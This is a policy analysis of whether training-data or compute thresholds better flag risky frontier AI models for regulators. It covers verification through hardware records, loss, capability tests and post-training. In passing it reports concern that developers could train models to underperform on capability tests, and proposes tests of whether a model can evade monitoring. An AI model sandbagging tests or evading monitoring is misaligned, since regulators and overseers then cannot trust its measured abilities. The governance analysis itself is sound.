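All of these schemes have to start before training. The developers of most existing models made no commitments and can't create them now. A law would therefore have to require records from any developer that planned to come near the threshold, since a model might cross it only after several rounds of further training. Large companies should be able to comply, because they decide months in advance roughly how much data to use. Under a content threshold with no minimum size, even a small university group would have to keep records from its first training update.

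Even a perfect record covers only the training run the developer declares, so a company could certify one model and secretly train another. Finding the second model would require evidence from chips and data centres. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes using such evidence to confirm that a data centre is not being used to train a leading model.

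## Data and compute thresholds compared as early signals of risk

Investigators need physical evidence to find a training run that a company has kept secret, and computing leaves far more of it than data does. This is one reason Heim and Koessler prefer compute thresholds to data-based ones. They made a rough first comparison of eleven metrics a regulator might use, and the table gives their ratings for five.

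| Metric | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to evade | Checkable by outsiders | Tracks cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and quality of training data | medium | medium | medium to high | medium to high | medium to high |
| Training compute | medium | high | high | high | high |
| Loss | medium to high | medium to high | high | medium | medium to high |
| Capability tests | medium to high | medium | low to medium | medium | medium to high |
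| Number of users | high for some risks, low for others | high | high | medium | medium |

Heim and Koessler call these ratings preliminary, and they rate each metric assuming that everything else about the model stays the same. That assumption favours data, because if two models have the same number of parameters, the one trained on more tokens also used more compute, so the two metrics should track risk about equally well. But a regulator has to compare models of very different sizes. Among the eleven scored models in the earlier token comparison, the rank correlation with capability is about 0.2 for tokens and 0.4 for compute. Without Llama 3.1 405B, an older model with by far the most compute, the correlations are about 0.25 and 0.7. The sample is tiny, but "medium" looks fair for compute and too high for the amount of data.

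The table's rating may be too low for the content of data, which it doesn't rate separately. Biological models trained without virus data did badly on virus tasks, a weakness that neither token counts nor compute would reveal.

The cost rating also fits token counts poorly. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, training Qwen3 0.6B on 36 trillion tokens would have cost about $90,000. Llama 3.1 405B used less than half as many tokens and would have cost about $27 million.

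"Medium to high" also seems too generous a rating for data's resistance to evasion, since a developer can easily lower its count by changing tokenizers or repeating text. The "high" rating for compute is justified because, with a given training method, using less compute makes a weaker model. Heim and Koessler don't count better training methods as evasion, since these spread gradually through the whole field. The distinction is reasonable when judging a company's motives, but the regulator misses the model in both cases.

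### How early would a regulator know?

Both metrics are available before training, though not at the same moment. Erben and colleagues list what the developer of a large model typically knows at each stage:

| Stage | When | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning infrastructure | 3 to 12 months before training | approximate number of parameters, maximum compute available |
| Designing the model | 1 to 3 months before | rough number of parameters, amount of training data, preliminary plan |
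| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | tested design and settings |
| Committing resources | a few days to 2 weeks before | final configuration and computing resources |
| Starting training | day 0 | actual use of the chips |
| Finishing training | usually 2 to 6 months later | exact compute |

A developer therefore knows roughly how much data it will use some weeks before it has a confident compute estimate. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers notify the regulator at that later point. (The report's executive summary is less strict about the dates, and recommends a first notice three to four weeks before training.)

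Knowing the size of the dataset early is less of an advantage than it appears, because the developer also has a rough parameter count at that stage and can estimate compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Suppose it expects to train a model with 300 to 500 billion active parameters on 12 to 18 trillion tokens. Training would take between 2.2 × 10^25 and 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer already knows that the model will pass the EU's compute threshold, but not whether it would pass a data threshold of 15 trillion tokens. A developer has to wait for a better compute estimate only if its range includes the compute threshold.

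The content of the data can give a much earlier warning, because a team that wants to model how viruses spread has chosen its subject before it collects any data.

These timelines assume a single large run with a clear beginning. Erben and colleagues think that some developers may be moving towards continuous training, in which they keep updating a model and the compute builds up gradually. They suggest that these developers notify the regulator when they commit to a training programme they expect to pass the threshold within a set period. The same approach could work for a threshold on the number of tokens, but not for one on content, because some of the data won't exist yet when the developer commits.

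Large-scale post-training shortens the warning time under both data and compute thresholds. The developer already has a design and may need few scaling experiments, so it can go from decision to finished model much faster. A threshold on pretraining tokens would give no new signal, because the base model passed it or fell short long before. With reinforcement learning, the number of tokens also depends on how long the model's answers turn out to be, so it is harder to plan than compute, which the developer can plan as a number of chips for a number of weeks.

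Post-training compute is hard for outsiders to estimate, even after training ends. For DeepSeek-R1, Epoch AI's figures imply that the extra training took about 6% of the compute used for its base model, while Erben and colleagues put post-training at roughly 20% of R1's compute budget.

### What outsiders can check

A large training run uses tens of thousands of AI chips and a lot of electricity. This leaves records of chip sales and power use, as well as billing records if the chips belong to a cloud company. Officials can compare these records with each other and with what the developer reports.

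The simplest check is to ask the developer for two estimates of training compute, one based on its chips and running time and the other on parameters and tokens. The two usually agree to within a factor of two, so Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of false reporting. Officials could calculate a third estimate from energy use. But the developer may supply all the inputs, and could carefully falsify them so that the estimates match.

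A cloud company's records are harder to fake. They show how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and how the chips were connected. The records give only an upper limit on the size of a training run, because the customer may have used some of the time for other work. European officials would often need help from abroad to get them, since about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. A developer could also split its work among several cloud companies or use its own data centre.

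To find undeclared training runs, officials need to know who has enough chips. Erben and colleagues discuss requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks do, and mapping big computing clusters using public reports, chip sales and satellite images. President Biden's executive order required companies to report clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. With 40% of that capacity in use, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days and 10^25 in about three. A cluster a tenth of the size would take about a month to reach 10^25. Lowering a compute threshold therefore increases the number of clusters that officials have to watch.

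Data offers few of the physical checks that compute does. The text used to train Llama 3.1 405B, around 60 terabytes, would fit on a few hard drives. Copying it leaves the original unchanged, so any number of developers can use the same data at once, whereas a chip can't work on two training runs at full speed. A data centre's electricity bill also doesn't show whether it is processing textbooks or virus genomes.

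Compute can provide a rough check on the amount of data, though. The usual formula, rearranged, is

D = C / (6 × N)

If officials know a model's compute from its hardware, and its active parameters, they can calculate the number of training tokens. If the compute figure is off by up to a factor of two, Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens could appear to be about 8 to 31 trillion. An estimate this rough would expose a developer that declared 3 trillion tokens for such a model, but not one that declared 9 trillion and used 12 trillion. To catch the smaller discrepancy, officials would need a proof of training data or something close to it.

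Some data could still serve as a point of control. Ordinary web text is widely available, but laboratory measurements of a dangerous virus begin with one team. Answers from a closed model all pass through its owner's computers, and a firm that sells specialist exercises to AI developers knows its customers. In each case, someone other than the developer can keep a record, and that record, unlike a count of operations, concerns a particular ability. The control may last only until the first leak, because someone who steals a dataset can train on it anywhere, whereas using a stolen training method still requires the chips.

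### Does compute still track capability?

A metric that is easy to check is of little use if it no longer identifies the models that matter. Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argued that smaller models increasingly outperform larger ones, and that the thresholds in law had no clear scientific basis and might soon be obsolete. It also said that training compute doesn't reflect improvements in optimisation and data. Erben and colleagues accept much of this in their reply. They want to use a threshold only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they want experts to adjust it continually. If a smaller model turns out to be dangerous, the European Commission can designate it separately.

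On data quality, the report answers that regulators should adjust the threshold when better data lets developers achieve more with less compute. This is its least convincing reply, because a lower threshold affects every developer, including those whose data hasn't improved, and can't distinguish a well-chosen dataset from a poor one of the same size. It also conflicts with the report's recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, on the grounds that 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk.

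The report describes two developments that could undermine compute thresholds. Developers might keep improving old base models through post-training that uses little compute, or efficiency might grow faster than compute. In 2025 the report found no sign of the first and treated the second as more pressing.

Anthropic's figures from December 2026 suggest that both deserve more weight now. They come from Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, two Anthropic co-founders who were listed first on the 2020 paper on scaling laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models since 2023. The table gives some of these figures, with others for OpenAI's models, from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. The capability score is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each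 company measured loss on different text, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Most gains of this kind come from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't reflect.

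Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. The total includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification from McCandlish. A reply points out that because Anthropic said only "most", the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

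Kaplan argues that better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs have. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 operations. Compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But the total compute used for one model, which is the measure in the laws, is weakly linked to capability.

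This matters most in the United States, where California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models would fall below that. It had supported California's threshold as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. The EU's threshold is already 10^25, and the new figures are a good reason to leave it there.

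Any fixed compute threshold would soon be outdated. If efficiency triples every year, then after three years a developer needs only a twenty-seventh of the compute for the same result. A threshold of 10^26 operations set in 2023 would therefore have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^24 in 2026 to cover equally capable models. Erben and colleagues report that computation also gets about 1.35 times cheaper each year. At that rate, a run of 3.7 × 10^24 operations would cost about $1.4 million in 2026, which many start-ups could afford. Heim and Koessler foresaw that regulators would have to choose between lowering the threshold to cover ever smaller developers and moving it with the frontier, which would leave models at the older level of capability uncovered.

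### Would a data criterion have caught these models?

A threshold of 10 trillion tokens would probably have covered the 2026 Claude models. None of the big closed developers gives an exact count, but Google, OpenAI and Meta each report in their public summaries for the EU that a recent model was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, and Anthropic is unlikely to have used much less. But the threshold would also cover almost every other model, even one as small as SmolLM3, so it would not have distinguished the Claude models from the rest.

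A threshold on pretraining data would not have registered the improvement from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The capability score rose by more than 10 points while the loss stayed the same, which suggests that pretraining, including its data, contributed little to the gain.

Better data presumably explains some of the algorithmic progress since then. In principle, a quality criterion could identify an efficient model that falls below a compute threshold, but no existing quality score is reliable enough. Pretraining loss comes closest, since it reflects the data, the design and the compute together. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A company can measure loss after pretraining and before reinforcement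 learning, so this signal is available later than a compute estimate but earlier than most capability tests.

Heim and Koessler rate loss as hard to evade, but Kaplan disagrees, at least if loss is used as a limit. According to 机器之心, he argues that a developer could make its loss look worse without harming the finished model, for example by changing how training slows down at the end or by adding a second training objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost the company almost nothing. He also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Such a limit would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

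A criterion based on the content of post-training might be a better early signal. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each with tasks and a way to score the results. A law could require developers to report environments that train listed skills, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. Unlike a token count or a loss figure, this would cover the stage of training where much of the recent improvement happened. But a developer could describe its environments vaguely, and ordinary programming tasks may also make a model better at hacking.

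### Testing the model or regulating the company

Capability tests measure what the finished model can do, so they don't need a proxy, but their results can come late. In November 2026, Anthropic was already using its strongest internal model, which scored 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for its best released model. If a law required test results only at release, the regulator would learn about such a model after the company had started using it.

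Heim and Koessler worry that developers can train models to underperform on tests. Kaplan thinks a broad capability index is harder to manipulate than loss, since a company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results. Both views may be right, because a company has little reason to weaken a model at everything but could hide one dangerous skill without losing many customers.

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, and a company might have to wait some days before using a new model for further AI development.

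Another option is to regulate companies instead of individual models. The original RAISE Act partly did this by placing its duties on developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models. Company rules suit the pattern Kaplan describes, because a company's total spending on compute includes the experiments and synthetic data behind an efficient model, even if the final run is small. Officials also wouldn't have to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one. But such rules miss small organisations, such as a university laboratory with dangerous virus data, and a data criterion has the most to add in those cases.

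### Combining data with compute

Adding a minimum number of training tokens to a compute threshold achieves little. In the earlier comparison, a threshold of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP caught all five of the strongest models and three weaker ones. Also requiring at least 15 trillion tokens would remove one false alarm, DeepSeek-V3, but also one of the strong models, DeepSeek-R1, because both have the same base. Limiting the compute threshold to models released since January 2025 instead would work better, leaving only one false alarm, Llama 4 Scout. That cutoff benefits from hindsight, since V3 came out just a month before R1, but a model's release date does add information that its compute doesn't provide.

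The type of training data is a more promising signal of risk than the amount. Regulators could use it to lower the compute threshold for some models, as in the American biological clause, or as a separate trigger for narrow models. The table compares a general threshold with an example of each approach. The lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP applies to models trained on at least 100 billion tokens of biological sequences. The token figure is arbitrary and serves only as an illustration. The separate trigger applies to any model trained on restricted virus data. The last two models in the table are hypothetical.

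| Model | Total compute, FLOP | General threshold, 10^25 | Lower threshold for biology, 10^23 | Any restricted virus data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | yes | no | no |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.3 × 10^23 | no | no | no |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model | 6 × 10^23 | no | yes | no |
| Llama 3.1 8B, further trained on 1 billion tokens of restricted virus data | 7.2 × 10^23 | no | no | yes |
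| New model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens of restricted virus data | 6 × 10^19 | no | no | yes |

The lower threshold uses an amount of biological data instead of a share, which closes the loophole in the American clause. But it would also cover a model of crop proteins, and it misses both virus models. The smaller virus model used less than a thousandth of the compute needed to reach that threshold, so any compute threshold low enough to cover it would also cover ordinary academic work.

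The separate trigger catches both, but it would also cover vaccine researchers. Legislators could start with a light requirement, such as a short report before training, and require safety tests only if the report raises concerns. The trigger would work only if someone had listed the sensitive data and recorded who received it, so it would suit biology better than hacking, where much of the relevant material is already public.

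For general-purpose models, data could instead serve as evidence once compute has triggered a review. A developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP would report its token counts, main data sources, synthetic data and reinforcement learning tasks. Officials could use this report to decide what to test. If much of post-training consisted of security exercises, for example, they would test the model's hacking ability first. They could also compare the reported token counts with hardware records. If a model did badly on tests of a subject it had been heavily trained on, they could examine it more closely.

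Vague definitions do less harm in data reports than in a threshold, because no duty depends on a particular quality score. The EU's documentation rules already cover much of this arrangement, though officials have to request the details. A developer could still understate its use of a sensitive source, and the reports would not cover an efficient model that stayed below the compute threshold. How useful the reports are would therefore depend on keeping that threshold low enough to include such models.
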